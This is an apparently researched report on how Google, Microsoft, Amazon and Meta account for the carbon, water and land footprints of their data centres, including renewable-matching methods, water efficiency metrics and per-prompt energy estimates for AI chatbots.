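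This was a good decision, and it made the accounts more accurate. The earlier market-based Scope 2 figure of 0.26 million tonnes was misleading, since Microsoft could keep it low only by continuing to buy certificates. But the change also makes the widely reported 25 per cent rise in Microsoft's total emissions a poor measure of how fast its physical footprint grew. The rise in market-based Scope 2 accounts for 60 per cent of that increase, and without it the total would have risen by about 10 per cent. With location-based Scope 2 in both years, the total would have risen by about 15 per cent.

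Most of the remaining emissions are in Asia. Microsoft attributes 2.05 million tonnes of its market-based emissions to that region and only 1,232 tonnes to North America, where it uses more than half its electricity. North America's location-based figure is 6.27 million tonnes, so clean grids do not explain the low market-based figure. Similarly, Asia-Pacific accounts for about a tenth of Google's electricity use but two thirds of its market-based emissions.

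### Chips, buildings and what Scope 3 leaves out

When Scope 2 is calculated by the market-based method, the supply chain makes up most of each of the four companies' footprints. Much of the recent growth comes from making servers and building data centres. Microsoft's emissions from capital goods, the category that includes both, rose 44 per cent to 9.04 million tonnes. Meta's emissions in the same category rose 58 per cent, and those from purchased goods and services rose 36 per cent, Clancy reported. Google attributes its increase to computing hardware, its transport and data centre construction, according to ESG Dive.

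Google reports a single figure of 8.98 million tonnes for capital goods and the electricity that customers use to run its devices, citing business confidentiality. It also states that the devices are not a material part of its Scope 3 total, so nearly all of the 8.98 million tonnes must come from hardware and buildings.

Fuel for Amazon's vans, aircraft and other equipment accounts for nearly all of its 15.41 million tonnes of Scope 1 emissions, and the company doesn't publish separate emissions for AWS, as Trellis notes in *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge*. Amazon's total emissions rose from 69.5 million tonnes to 80.8 million in 2025. McDonnell (2026) reports in *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* that the company's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, blamed data centre construction and expected emissions to keep rising for years. Emissions per dollar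 of revenue also rose by 3 per cent, the first increase since Amazon began tracking the measure in 2019.

Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a company that buys a server counts all the emissions from making it in the year of purchase, even if the server is used for six years. Its Scope 3 emissions therefore jump during a building boom. They would fall if construction slowed, even if every data centre kept running at full capacity, so a later drop may not mean that the company has cleaned up its supply chain.

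Scope 3 figures are also much less certain than electricity figures. Where companies lack data from a supplier, they often estimate emissions by multiplying their spending by the industry's average emissions per dollar. If the price of a chip doubles because demand is high, the estimate doubles too, even though the factory emits no more. For some of its spending, Microsoft still uses British industry averages published in March 2014, adjusted for inflation and exchange rates. It reports using supplier data for 78 per cent of its capital goods emissions. The figure for Google is about 7 per cent, but Google also models its main hardware components in detail, and the two companies may define supplier data differently.

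Both companies leave out some emissions from customers' devices. Microsoft excludes other manufacturers' computers that run its software, and Google excludes the phones and laptops that people use to reach its web services.

The total that Google usually publicises, its "ambition-based" footprint, leaves out much more. Google uses this figure to track progress towards its climate goals. It excludes some food and other purchases for Google's parent company, Alphabet, that Google considers peripheral or hard to influence. Google also subtracts certificates for clean electricity in its supply chain and for sustainable aviation fuel, ESG Dive reported.

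Google's three scopes add up to 18.85 million tonnes under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Scopes 1 and 2 come to 2.90 million tonnes. That is about 20 per cent of the ambition-based total, so the ambition-based total must be around 14.5 million tonnes, nearly a quarter lower than the full figure. The 18 per cent rise in Google's emissions that made the headlines refers to this smaller total, as does Brandt's statement that Google's footprint would have been five times larger without its clean energy and efficiency measures.

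Microsoft also publishes a total under its own criteria, which is slightly lower, at 20.29 million tonnes against 21.12 million. Most of the difference comes from how Microsoft counts the electricity used by Xbox consoles and Surface computers. Meta's net total is 11.9 million tonnes, against 21.7 million on a location-based method. Scope 2 accounts for about 8.2 million tonnes of that gap. The other 1.6 million or so presumably comes from contracts and certificates that Meta applies to its supply chain.

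### What the accountants checked

Accounting firms have given most of these figures only limited assurance. For these reviews, they questioned staff, looked for odd patterns and tested a selection of calculations and records. A fuller examination would have ended with an opinion on whether the company had followed the reporting rules, but a review lets accountants state only that they are "not aware of any material modifications" that the figures need. Ernst & Young reached that conclusion for Google and Amazon, and Deloitte did for Microsoft.

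The reviews differ in how much they cover. Ernst & Young reviewed all three scopes for Google, but warned that the Scope 3 figures depend on many estimates and assumptions. Its report on Amazon covers only Scopes 1 and 2, which make up less than a quarter of Amazon's emissions. Deloitte reviewed all three scopes for Microsoft for the latest year. It gave no assurance on earlier years or on progress towards goals, so Deloitte's review does not cover the starting figure for the 945 per cent increase.

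Accountants also check a figure against criteria that the company has chosen or written. Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's claim to use 100 per cent "direct renewable" electricity, and Ernst & Young reviewed a similar claim by Google. Each firm tested whether the company had followed its own definition and was not asked whether that definition was sensible. Ernst & Young's review of Google excludes progress towards the company's climate ambitions, and the schedule it reviewed omits the ambition-based total.

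### How a company reaches 100 per cent

Microsoft used 37.0 TWh of electricity in the year to June 2025 and matched 34.5 TWh of it with renewable power that it generated or bought under contract. That is 93 per cent. It reports 100 per cent because its formula for "direct renewable electricity" has another term:

direct renewable share = (own generation + contracted renewable power + renewable part of the grid mix) ÷ total electricity use

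If a data centre buys ordinary electricity on a grid where wind and hydropower supply 40 per cent, Microsoft may count 40 per cent of that electricity as renewable. It does so only where it considers this defensible, for example where the utility has retired the certificates on behalf of all its customers. Microsoft needed to count about 2.5 TWh from the grid mix to go from 93 to 100 per cent renewable electricity.

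There is a fair argument for this, because a company on a grid that runs almost entirely on hydropower already receives renewable electricity, and requiring it to buy the same amount again would be odd. But the company has done nothing to make that power available, so the 100 per cent figure combines its own efforts with those of utilities and governments.

Even the 93 per cent seems to rely on renewable power bought outside the regions where Microsoft needed it. At the average carbon intensity of the Asian grids Microsoft uses, its market-based emissions in Asia correspond to about 3.6 TWh of unmatched electricity, more than the 2.5 TWh it left unmatched worldwide. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft bought more renewable power than it needed in some regions, and the surplus counted towards the global percentage but could not reduce its emissions in Asia.

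Google discloses how it reaches 100 per cent renewable power. It first counts the renewable power already on the grids it uses, which came to 10.6 TWh in 2025. It then adds enough contracted power to cover the rest, including surplus purchases in regions where renewable power is abundant. Ernst & Young's report on Google shows that the company allocates 36.2 TWh of renewable electricity to the regions where it used the power. That is 83 per cent of its total use, but the share in Asia-Pacific is 15 per cent.

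Annual matching ignores the time of day as well as geography. Suppose a data centre runs at a steady 10 megawatts and uses 240 MWh a day. Its owner has a contract with a solar farm that generates the same amount each day, all within eight hours of daylight. On an annual basis, the match is 100 per cent. But the data centre uses only 80 MWh during those eight hours, so the solar farm can supply only a third of its electricity directly. If 30 per cent of the grid's power is carbon-free during the other 16 hours, that adds 48 MWh, bringing the carbon-free share to 53 per cent when measured hour by hour.

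Google publishes a figure of this kind, which averaged about 65 per cent in 2025, down from 66 per cent in 2024. Keeping it almost steady while electricity use grew by more than a third was an achievement. But the share varies widely by region. In Asia-Pacific it was 13 per cent, S&P Global reported, partly because Singapore, Taiwan and Japan have little land for wind and solar farms.

### Testing the 2030 request

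Guterres asked companies to "power every data centre with renewable energy by 2030", according to the United Nations' *LONDON / GUTERRES CLIMATE AND ENERGY*. If annual matching is enough, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had, by their own accounts, already met this goal before he spoke. His request more naturally means that each site needs its own renewable power, which none of the four has pledged.

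| Company | Climate goal | Electricity goal or claim | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Net zero by 2030, including a halving of emissions from 2019 | Carbon-free power in every hour by 2030 | Keeps both goals but says they are getting harder to reach |
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 | 100% direct renewable power by 2025 | Reports meeting the electricity goal and now supports all carbon-free sources |
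| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 100% annual matching | Keeps the 2040 goal and has added a 2030 target for the carbon intensity of its electricity |
| Meta | Net zero in 2030 | 100% annual matching with "clean and renewable" power | Reconsidering the 2030 date |

Google's goal of carbon-free power in every hour is stricter than Guterres's target about when and where power is generated, but looser about technology because it allows nuclear power. Google has agreed to buy 615 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Iowa that is due to restart in 2029, and power from 500 megawatts of small reactors planned for 2030 to 2035. The Iowa plant would raise Google's hourly carbon-free share and lower its emissions, but would not bring the company closer to Guterres's renewable power target. Excluding nuclear power is hard to defend if the purpose is to cut carbon.

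The companies' claims are harder to compare because the terms used for their energy differ. Microsoft's definition of renewable electricity covers wind, solar, hydropower, geothermal and biomass. Amazon says it has matched its use with "renewable energy" for three years in a row, while Trellis describes the same match as "carbon-free energy", a term that normally includes nuclear. Meta's goal uses the phrase "clean and renewable", which can also include nuclear, and its contracts include some nuclear power.

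Another gap is that Google's 100 per cent match appears to leave out the overhead electricity at leased colocation sites, which the company counts under Scope 3.

The companies are doing worse on their wider climate goals than on renewable electricity. Google's ambition-based emissions were 81 per cent above their 2019 level in 2025, when it was supposed to be on the way to halving them. Microsoft's total emissions are 58 per cent above their 2020 level. It aims to be carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon from the atmosphere than it emits. It expects the 29 removal projects it added in 2025 to remove more than 45 million tonnes over three decades. That averages about 1.5 million tonnes a year, while the company currently emits about 20 million. Nakagawa declined to tell Axios directly whether Microsoft was still on track for 2030.

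Meta is the only one of the four to reconsider its deadline publicly. Its Scope 3 emissions have more than doubled since 2021, and it has a separate goal of keeping them at or below the 2021 level by the end of 2031. Its executives blamed the pace of AI expansion, long waits to connect clean power to the grid and slow growth in the supply of low-carbon building materials. They did not say what the new date might be or when they would decide.

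### New gas plants

Several of these companies are also adding gas-fired power, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of renewable power for every data centre. The largest projects are for Meta. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired units with more than 5,200 megawatts of capacity to serve Meta's data centres, Harder reported. Ohio regulators have approved a 200-megawatt gas plant for the company, and a 521-megawatt project is under construction in Utah.

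If the Louisiana units ran at 60 per cent of capacity and emitted 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, they would produce about 11 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, nearly as much as Meta's entire net footprint in 2025. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Letter to Meta* asked the company why it had decided to rely mainly on gas for a very large data centre when carbon-free sources were available.

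Meta has contracted more than 30 gigawatts of clean energy, but less than half of that capacity is generating power so far. It is also seeking to pay for cleaner gas production elsewhere to offset some of the methane emissions linked to its gas use.

Microsoft is developing at least two data centres that will rely on gas, in Texas and West Virginia. Nakagawa cited reliability and the need to bring power online quickly. Brandt has not ruled out gas for new Google data centres in the short term, according to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*.

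These plants may barely affect a company's market-based emissions. If a utility owns the plant and sells the power to Meta, the emissions count under Meta's Scope 2, and Meta could bring its market-based figure close to zero by buying enough renewable contracts or certificates. If Meta owned and ran the plant, the emissions would count under Scope 1, which electricity certificates cannot reduce. The location-based figure would not fully reflect a new plant either, because it spreads the plant's emissions across everyone on the grid.

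Amazon's accounts show a smaller mismatch of this kind. The company claims a 100 per cent renewable match, but its Scope 2 emissions rose in 2025, which S&P Global (2026) interpreted as a sign that Amazon relies partly on conventional power stations as it expands.

### Should companies match every hour?

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is revising its Scope 2 rules. Its draft, released for consultation in October 2025, would require companies making market-based claims to match clean power to their electricity use hour by hour. The power would also have to come from a grid that could deliver it to the buyer. In mid-2026 this was still a proposal, and companies were reporting under the existing annual rules.

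Google has already begun to use certificates that record the hour in which a plant generated the power. Under hourly rules, its reported emissions would probably be much higher. About 35 per cent of its data centres' electricity, or 15 TWh, was not carbon-free when they used it. If all of that came from gas plants emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the emissions would total about 6 million tonnes, twice the current market-based figure. Any coal power would raise the total.

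Supporters of hourly matching want companies to pay for power at the times when clean electricity is scarce. A company that needs only an annual match can keep buying cheap solar power, even on a grid that already has plenty at midday, while an hourly requirement gives it a reason to pay for batteries, geothermal plants or nuclear power as well. The hourly rule would also end claims of 100 per cent renewable power by companies whose data centres run on gas every night.

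The practical objection is that the market for hourly certificates is new and small. Brandt told Trellis that it would take time to grow. Companies in places such as Singapore might be unable to buy enough local clean power at any price, and small firms may not have the hourly data they would need.

A more serious objection is that hourly matching could direct money to projects that avoid less CO₂. Suppose a company can afford either a solar farm that displaces 100 GWh of coal power in another country, or batteries that shift 40 GWh of clean power into the night on its own fairly clean grid. If coal power emits 900 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, the solar farm avoids 90,000 tonnes. If the power displaced on the company's own grid emits 200 grams, the batteries avoid 8,000 tonnes. Under hourly rules, the company would get credit for the batteries but none for the solar farm.

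That comparison depends on which power stations would have run without the solar farm and whether someone else would have built the farm anyway, neither of which can be measured directly. Hourly matching needs only records of consumption and generation, so outsiders can check it much more easily. A company that believes its distant solar farms do more good could still publish an estimate of the emissions they avoid, as long as it reports this separately from its own data centres' emissions.

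## What do the companies report about water and land?

Google consumed about 41 billion litres of water (10.9 billion US gallons) in 2025. That was 34 per cent more than the year before and over twice the 2021 figure, Axios reported. Microsoft consumed 8.2 billion litres in the year to June 2025, and Meta consumed 3.1 billion in 2024. Amazon's data centres took in 9.5 billion litres in 2025, but that total includes water they later sent to the sewer, so it isn't comparable with the other three companies' figures. None of the four appears to publish how much land its data centres or their electricity supply take up.

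### How cooling uses water

Water withdrawal is all the water that a site takes in, usually from the local utility. Water consumption is the part that does not return to its source. Most of the water a data centre consumes evaporates during cooling, though Meta's *Our approach to water restoration* (2026) names irrigation of the grounds as another significant cause. A utility has to supply all the water withdrawn, even if half of it comes back as wastewater, while the river basin loses only the water consumed. Data centres also consume water indirectly, because generating their electricity uses up water at power stations and reservoirs, often far from the site.

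Companies compare the efficiency of their cooling with water usage effectiveness, or WUE:

WUE = litres of water used on site ÷ kilowatt-hours used by the computing equipment

"Used" can mean either withdrawn or consumed, so two companies can calculate WUE differently.

A data centre whose computers use 100 GWh a year turns nearly all of that energy into heat. Evaporating a litre of water removes about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so cooling towers that removed all of it would evaporate about 150 million litres a year. Evaporation leaves behind minerals that the operator has to flush out with more water. If flushing takes another 50 million litres, the site withdraws 200 million litres in total.

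The operator could instead circulate the same water in a closed loop and use chillers and fans to pass the heat to the outside air. The table uses assumed values of 15 GWh for the extra electricity this takes and 4 litres for the water the grid consumes per kilowatt-hour.

| | Evaporative cooling | Closed loop, cooled by air |
|---|---|---|
| Water withdrawn on site | 200 million litres | almost none |
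| Water consumed on site | 150 million litres | almost none |
| WUE, by consumption | 1.5 | almost 0 |
| Total electricity | 110 GWh | 125 GWh |
| Indirect water | 440 million litres | 500 million litres |
| On-site consumption plus indirect water | 590 million litres | 500 million litres |

The Information makes the common objection that low-water cooling moves more of the water use to the grid. In this example, it adds 60 million litres at power stations but saves 150 million on site. Closed-loop cooling would increase total water use only if the grid consumed more than 10 litres per kilowatt-hour. A larger drawback is that the site needs 14 per cent more electricity, which adds emissions.

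In a cool climate, a data centre can use outside air for cooling most of the year, with little water and not much extra electricity. Amazon's data centres do this about 90 per cent of the time and use evaporative cooling for the rest, according to WaterTechOnline's *Amazon reports industry-leading data center water efficiency*. They presumably need the water mostly in hot weather, when other local users also need more, and an annual total doesn't show that peak.

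Google tends to favour evaporative cooling. Its *Driving sustainable innovation for society* accepts that water cooling will increase the company's water footprint, but defends it as a way to save energy until grids are cleaner. Where local water is at high risk, Google looks for air cooling or recycled water instead. Microsoft is promoting closed-loop cooling, and TechRadar's *A new approach* reported a claim by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the company's 315-acre site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, would use about as much water in a year as one restaurant. That may well be true of the site, but the claim leaves out indirect water use.

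Public anger may rule out cooling that consumes water before engineers do. Aaron Bilyeu of the data centre developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure said in Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* (2026) that the "court of public opinion" no longer accepts consuming water for cooling.

### The four companies' totals

| Company and period | Water reported | WUE | Indirect water |
|---|---|---|---|
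| Google, 2025 | 41.3 billion litres consumed | not published, about 1.1 by calculation | not published |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 13.3 billion withdrawn, 8.2 billion consumed | 0.27, as quoted by Amazon | not published |
| Amazon data centres, 2025 | 9.5 billion withdrawn | 0.12 | tracked but not published |
| Meta, 2024 | 5.6 billion withdrawn, 3.1 billion consumed | 0.19 | 72.2 billion litres |

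Amazon has the best WUE, and it uses the stricter definition. AWS counts the water its data centres withdraw, while Meta's 0.19 seems to count only consumption and would be about 0.25 if it counted withdrawals. Amazon compared its published result with consumption rates of 0.27 for Microsoft, 0.19 for Meta and 1.15 for Google, according to The Executive Brief's *Amazon reports 2.5 billion gallons of datacenter water use in 2025*. If anything, this understates Amazon's lead, because it compares Amazon's withdrawals with the other companies' consumption. Amazon's claim to be seven times better than the industry average is weaker, because Amazon calculated the average of 0.84 itself, and its *Water stewardship* indicates that it used consumption data.

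WUE is a ratio, like PUE, and for years Amazon published it without a total. The 2.5 billion gallons (9.5 billion litres) that AWS disclosed in June 2026 was its first withdrawal figure, according to Trellis' *Behind Amazon's industry-leading water efficiency score*. AWS also said that withdrawals at the sites it owns and operates had fallen by 2 per cent. Its WUE improved by 20 per cent over the same period. If both figures cover the same sites, the energy used by their computers grew by more than a fifth.

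An outsider can try to estimate Amazon's undisclosed electricity use from its water total and WUE. Dividing 9.5 billion litres by 0.12 litres per kWh gives 79 TWh for the computers, or about 90 TWh with overhead. But Amazon's location-based emissions suggest only 55 to 73 TWh for the whole company. Perhaps the water total includes leased data centres that the WUE leaves out, since Quartz (2026) describes the total as covering Amazon's worldwide data centres. Amazon's grids may also be cleaner than the emissions-based estimate assumed. Amazon could resolve the discrepancy by publishing its electricity use.

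Amazon's WUE also doesn't show where the water came from or how much evaporated. AWS does report both WUE and PUE in its fact sheets for individual states.

Meta gives much more detail. It lists withdrawals for each of 18 data centres it owns, the largest being 571 million litres at Clonee in Ireland, and a combined 883 million litres for leased ones. Meta discloses in a footnote that building data centres used another 1,019 million litres, which would add 18 per cent to its reported withdrawals if included. The index also appears to contain an error. For 2021, it lists consumption of 162 million litres at data centres and 2,406 million at offices, the same figures it lists elsewhere for areas with and without water stress.

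An area is under water stress when it has trouble meeting the freshwater needs of its people and ecosystems. Half of Microsoft's withdrawals and 48 per cent of its consumption are in areas of high or extremely high stress. Meta's shares were lower in 2024, at 30 and 24 per cent, but its consumption in stressed areas rose by 48 per cent from the year before, while its total consumption barely changed. Google reports that 87 per cent of its freshwater withdrawals in 2025 came from sources at low or medium risk. The remaining 13 per cent isn't comparable with Microsoft's half, because Google uses its own method to judge risk.

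### Microsoft's water by location

Microsoft's *Data Fact Sheet* (2026) gives water withdrawals for the same 29 locations as its electricity figures. Here are seven of them. The litres per kilowatt-hour are calculated from each location's total electricity, so they are slightly lower than the true WUE.

| Location | Electricity | Water withdrawn | Litres per kWh | Non-potable share | Water replenished |
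|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quincy, Washington | 1,382 GWh | 1,292 million litres | 0.94 | 74% | 833 million litres |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 954 GWh | 981 million litres | 1.03 | none | 2,675 million litres |
| Singapore | 339 GWh | 423 million litres | 1.25 | 99% | none planned |
| San Antonio, Texas | 1,441 GWh | 420 million litres | 0.29 | 79% | 922 million litres |
| Boydton, Virginia | 3,114 GWh | 362 million litres | 0.12 | none | none yet |
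| Jakarta, Indonesia | 22 GWh | 84 million litres | 3.8 | none | none yet |
| Dublin, Ireland | 1,309 GWh | 18 million litres | 0.01 | none | none yet |

Microsoft's data centres in Phoenix withdrew more than 50 times as much water as those in Dublin, though they used less electricity. Quincy and Phoenix together accounted for nearly half of the water withdrawn at the listed locations. Quincy got most of its water from recycled or other non-potable sources, while Phoenix, which is in a desert, reported using none from such sources. Microsoft's company-wide total does not show these local differences.

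The 29 locations withdrew 4,717 million litres of water, 36 per cent of Microsoft's total of 13,266 million. Leased data centres and other sites not on the list withdrew the rest.

The gap is largest in Asia. Microsoft withdrew 4.082 billion litres of water there, and the locations it lists account for 14 per cent of that. For the other 3.5 billion litres or so, more than a quarter of the company's total withdrawals, Microsoft gives no location more precise than the continent. The listed locations account for 6 per cent of withdrawals in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 55 per cent in North America.

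Microsoft's consumption figure is less certain than its withdrawal figure. Utility bills show how much water its largest sites take in, but most sites do not meter the water going out. Microsoft estimates consumption from WUE figures at data centres without these meters, and assumes that most offices without them consume 10 per cent of the water they take in. Its latest fact sheet also revises the totals for earlier years, partly because the company found water it had not reported. As with electricity, Deloitte reviewed only the company totals.

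### Google's objection to an average

Google publishes no company-wide WUE. According to Axios, Google argues that a global average would hide how it chooses cooling based on local water risk. De Vries-Gao estimated the average from Google's own data, and by his estimate Google would rank last of the four.

Google's data centres used 42.5 TWh in 2025. At a PUE of 1.09, about 39 TWh of that went to the computers. Dividing Google's 41.3 billion litres of water by 39 TWh gives about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, nine times Amazon's figure. The water total includes a little from Google's offices, but this can't explain much of the gap.

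Google is right that averages can mislead. Microsoft's locations range from 0.01 to 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, and using a litre of water does less harm in a wet place than in a dry one. Google's figure is also high partly because using more water helps keep its PUE low. For every 100 GWh of computing, Google uses about 109 GWh of electricity in total and 106 million litres of water, while AWS uses 114 GWh and 12 million litres, though differences in climate and equipment must explain part of that gap.

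But Google publishes an average PUE for all its data centres, which hides local differences in the same way. The objection doesn't justify leaving out the average WUE, though it is a good reason to also publish WUE for each site, with the local water risk beside it.

Google was early to publish water volumes for individual sites, starting with figures for 2021. Trellis' *Sip or guzzle* reported that Google's data centre in Douglas County, Georgia, withdrew 422 million gallons that year, of which only 13.2 million were drinking water. Most of the rest was treated wastewater from a plant that Google had paid for. The total alone would therefore have greatly overstated the site's burden on the public supply.

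### Water that companies say they put back

All four companies also pay for replenishment projects, which are meant to restore water to rivers and aquifers. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) puts the water the company replenished in 2025 at 7.7 billion gallons, or 78 per cent of its freshwater consumption. That percentage implies freshwater consumption of about 9.9 billion gallons, so Google's total consumption of 10.9 billion gallons includes about a billion from other sources, such as reclaimed wastewater. Google replenished 71 per cent of that total.

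Google has pledged to replenish 120 per cent of the freshwater it consumes, Trellis reported. Google expects its current projects to supply more than 19 billion gallons a year by 2030. If its consumption kept growing by 34 per cent a year, it would exceed that amount in 2027.

In a replenishment project, a company might pay to mend leaking pipes, line an irrigation canal or leave more water in a river, and a consultant then estimates the volume gained. These projects rarely put water back where a data centre took it out. Meta counts "volumetric water benefits", a measure that also covers improvements in water quality. For example, it helped to plant 70,000 trees on burnt land in California and expects this to restore 37.3 million gallons a year by reducing runoff and erosion, which isn't the same as adding that much water to the supply.

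Location is the bigger problem because water mostly stays within its river basin. If a company drains an aquifer in one basin and restores a wetland in another, the first basin is still short of water. By contrast, a cut in carbon dioxide emissions in one country can offset emissions in another, because a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from.

Microsoft's projects restored about 6.2 billion litres of water across seven of the 29 locations, more than it withdrew at all 29. Phoenix and Querétaro, in Mexico, account for 61 per cent of the restored water, though Querétaro's data centres withdrew only 19 million litres, against 1,119 million restored. Restoring water in Mexico does not refill aquifers in Washington state, where Microsoft withdrew 459 million litres more in Quincy than it replenished there.

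Microsoft replies that not every location needs replenishment or would benefit from it. This is reasonable, since an extra litre probably does more good in Phoenix than in Virginia. It is also a good reason to judge replenishment basin by basin and ignore the global total.

Meta's rules are the strictest in this respect. It requires projects to be hydrologically connected to the source of the water it uses, and it aims to restore 200 per cent of the water it consumes in areas of high water stress and 100 per cent in areas of medium stress. In 2025 its projects restored 2.9 billion gallons (11 billion litres), more than three times what the company consumed in 2024, so it would already have met a global target. But one project on the Provo River in Utah supplied 14 per cent of that volume, for a data centre that accounts for about 2 per cent of Meta's withdrawals.

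Even in the right basin, a project's benefits may not last as long as the data centre. According to Meta, the benefits of nature-based projects often last about ten years, and those of infrastructure projects ten to twenty. Meta's targets cover only water consumed at sites it owns, so they exclude leased data centres and all of its indirect water use.

### Who should answer for water at power stations?

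Meta is the only one of the four companies to report its indirect water use, which it puts at 72.2 billion litres for 2024, up 30 per cent from 2023. De Vries-Gao calculated that this was about 24 times the water consumed at Meta's data centres, but warned that nobody knows whether the ratio is typical.

Estimates of the water data centres use indirectly, through the electricity they consume, vary widely. Truthout's *Data Centers Consume Massive Amounts of Water* cites an estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that indirect water use was 12 times direct use in 2023. Bank of America estimates that electricity accounts for about 75 per cent of a data centre's water footprint, a ratio of three to one. Researchers disagree about how much reservoir evaporation to attribute to hydropower, which can change the result a great deal.

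The ratio also depends on how much water a company uses on site. Generating Meta's electricity consumed an average of 3.9 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. If the same average applied to Google, its indirect water use would be about 170 billion litres, or four times its on-site consumption. Microsoft's would be about 145 billion litres, or 18 times. Google's ratio would be lower because it uses so much water for cooling. A low ratio therefore doesn't show that a company uses little water, and volumes are a better guide here.

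Meta also publishes a lower figure for its indirect water use. The total falls from 72.2 billion litres to 5.1 billion if Meta counts the water used by the renewable plants it has contracts with instead of the water used by the grid. Meta calls the difference "avoided water consumption". This method is the water equivalent of market-based carbon accounting, but it has a more serious weakness, because a distant wind farm doesn't reduce the water that the local power station takes from its river. The larger figure is the better measure of the strain on local water.

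Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, a water research group in California, told Axios that it was "probably not totally fair" to hold companies accountable for indirect water use. A data centre operator doesn't choose how a utility cools its power stations, and the utility may already report the same water. But Gleick also called indirect use a legitimate question, and thought that asking about it would speed up the move to renewable sources that need little water.

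The argument that companies should disclose the water used to generate their electricity is stronger than the argument that they are to blame for it. They already report the emissions from the electricity they buy, although they don't run the power stations, and they could report water the same way. They also choose where to build and what power to contract for. Most importantly, a company that switches to air cooling will improve its on-site water figures while using more water elsewhere, and readers can't judge that trade-off from the on-site figures alone. Christopher Mims wrote in the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *An Updated Look at the Environmental Impact of A.I. Data Centres*, that in some regions companies use far more water than they report, depending on the source of their power.

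Amazon tracks its indirect water use but hasn't published it, and told Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid* that this was because the industry has no reporting standard. That description is fair. Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem* notes that company reports still vary widely, even though the first international standard on sustainable AI includes water footprint as a key metric. But the lack of consistent reporting is a poor reason not to publish a figure when Meta has published two versions. Amazon could do the same and state its method, keeping indirect water separate from on-site use so that a town can still see how much water a nearby data centre takes.

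Neither the companies' operational totals nor Meta's indirect figure includes the water used to make chips. AI uses far more water at chip factories and power stations than at data centres, according to a report by the water technology company Xylem and the research firm Global Water Intelligence, cited by The Information.

### Three meanings of land

The public record contains less information about land than about any other part of the companies' environmental impact. A company could report the land under its data centres, the land used to generate their electricity, or land it has paid to protect elsewhere, but only the first two belong in its footprint.

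Microsoft's land table gives a figure for protected land but none for the land the company uses, so readers can't compare the two. The protected land totals 16,266 acres (66 square kilometres), three quarters of it in Belize and the rest in the United States. Microsoft calculates this acreage by dividing its contribution to each project by the cost per acre.

Meta comes closest to disclosing the land under its data centres, but only indirectly. It has planned, planted or preserved more than 4,000 acres of its operating campuses as habitat, which it says is over half of their area, according to BrainAI Pro's *Meta 2025 Sustainability Report* (2025), a summary of the company's report. This biodiversity claim implies a total of very roughly 8,000 acres, or 32 square kilometres, excluding campuses still under construction.

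Some figures for single sites are public, such as the 315 acres at Mount Pleasant. Companies must know the area of the land they own, since they bought it and had to apply for permission to build on it. A list of sites with their acreage would be the easiest item in Guterres's request to produce.

Generating the electricity probably takes much more land than the data centers themselves. If a solar farm needs 3.5 acres for each gigawatt-hour it generates in a year, supplying all the electricity that Microsoft used in Boydton would take about 10,900 acres, nearly 35 times the area of the Mount Pleasant site. A gas plant needs far less space, though the wells and pipelines that supply it add to the total. As with Brazil's hydropower, switching to renewable power can therefore increase the land footprint.

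There is no agreed way to count that land. The turbines and roads of a wind farm occupy only a few per cent of its area, and farmers can use most of the rest. A company that counted the whole wind farm could report a footprint 20 or more times larger than one that counted only the turbines and roads, for the same electricity.

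## How much energy, water and carbon does one AI prompt use?

A short text prompt to a mainstream chatbot uses roughly 0.2 to 0.5 Wh of electricity, enough to run a 10-watt LED bulb for one to three minutes. Google reports that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.03 grams of CO₂e. OpenAI reports 0.34 Wh for an "average" ChatGPT query. Neither company's figures apply to the heavier work that people now give to AI. One task for a coding agent probably uses hundreds of times as much electricity, and no developer has published a figure for it.

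### How Google arrived at 0.24 Wh

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses machine power readings and a prompt count that outsiders lack. The researchers, who all worked at Google, listed every model behind the Gemini app, including the ones that only classify or route prompts, and identified the machines running each model. They multiplied each machine's power draw by the time it spent on the job and added the building's overhead, using the PUE of its campus. Then they divided the total by the number of prompts over a day or longer.

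| Part of the system | Energy per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Processors and memory of the host machines | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods and failures | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling, power losses and other building overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The researchers also calculated a lower figure, 0.10 Wh, to show what a narrower study would find. Counting only the working AI chips reduces the estimate from 0.24 Wh to 0.14 Wh. The rest of the drop comes from including only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres.

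Google deserves some credit for choosing the larger number as its headline, since 0.10 Wh would also have been accurate. Most other estimates leave out more. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 134 published estimates of the energy AI tasks use, and only 7 cover all four parts in the table.

Google calculated water and carbon from the energy figure rather than measuring them for each prompt. For water, it left out the building overhead and multiplied the remaining 0.22 Wh by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average water usage effectiveness (WUE) of the data centres that run its language models. This gives about 0.25 mL, which differs from the published 0.26 mL only by rounding. Google published this average WUE in a research paper, not in its yearly environmental report. The average covers only the fresh water that the sites themselves consume.

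To estimate carbon emissions, the researchers used Google's market-based average for 2024, 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. This gave 0.023 grams per prompt for electricity, to which they added 0.010 grams, mainly for making the chips and servers. With the location-based average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same prompt would come to about 0.09 grams, three times the published figure.

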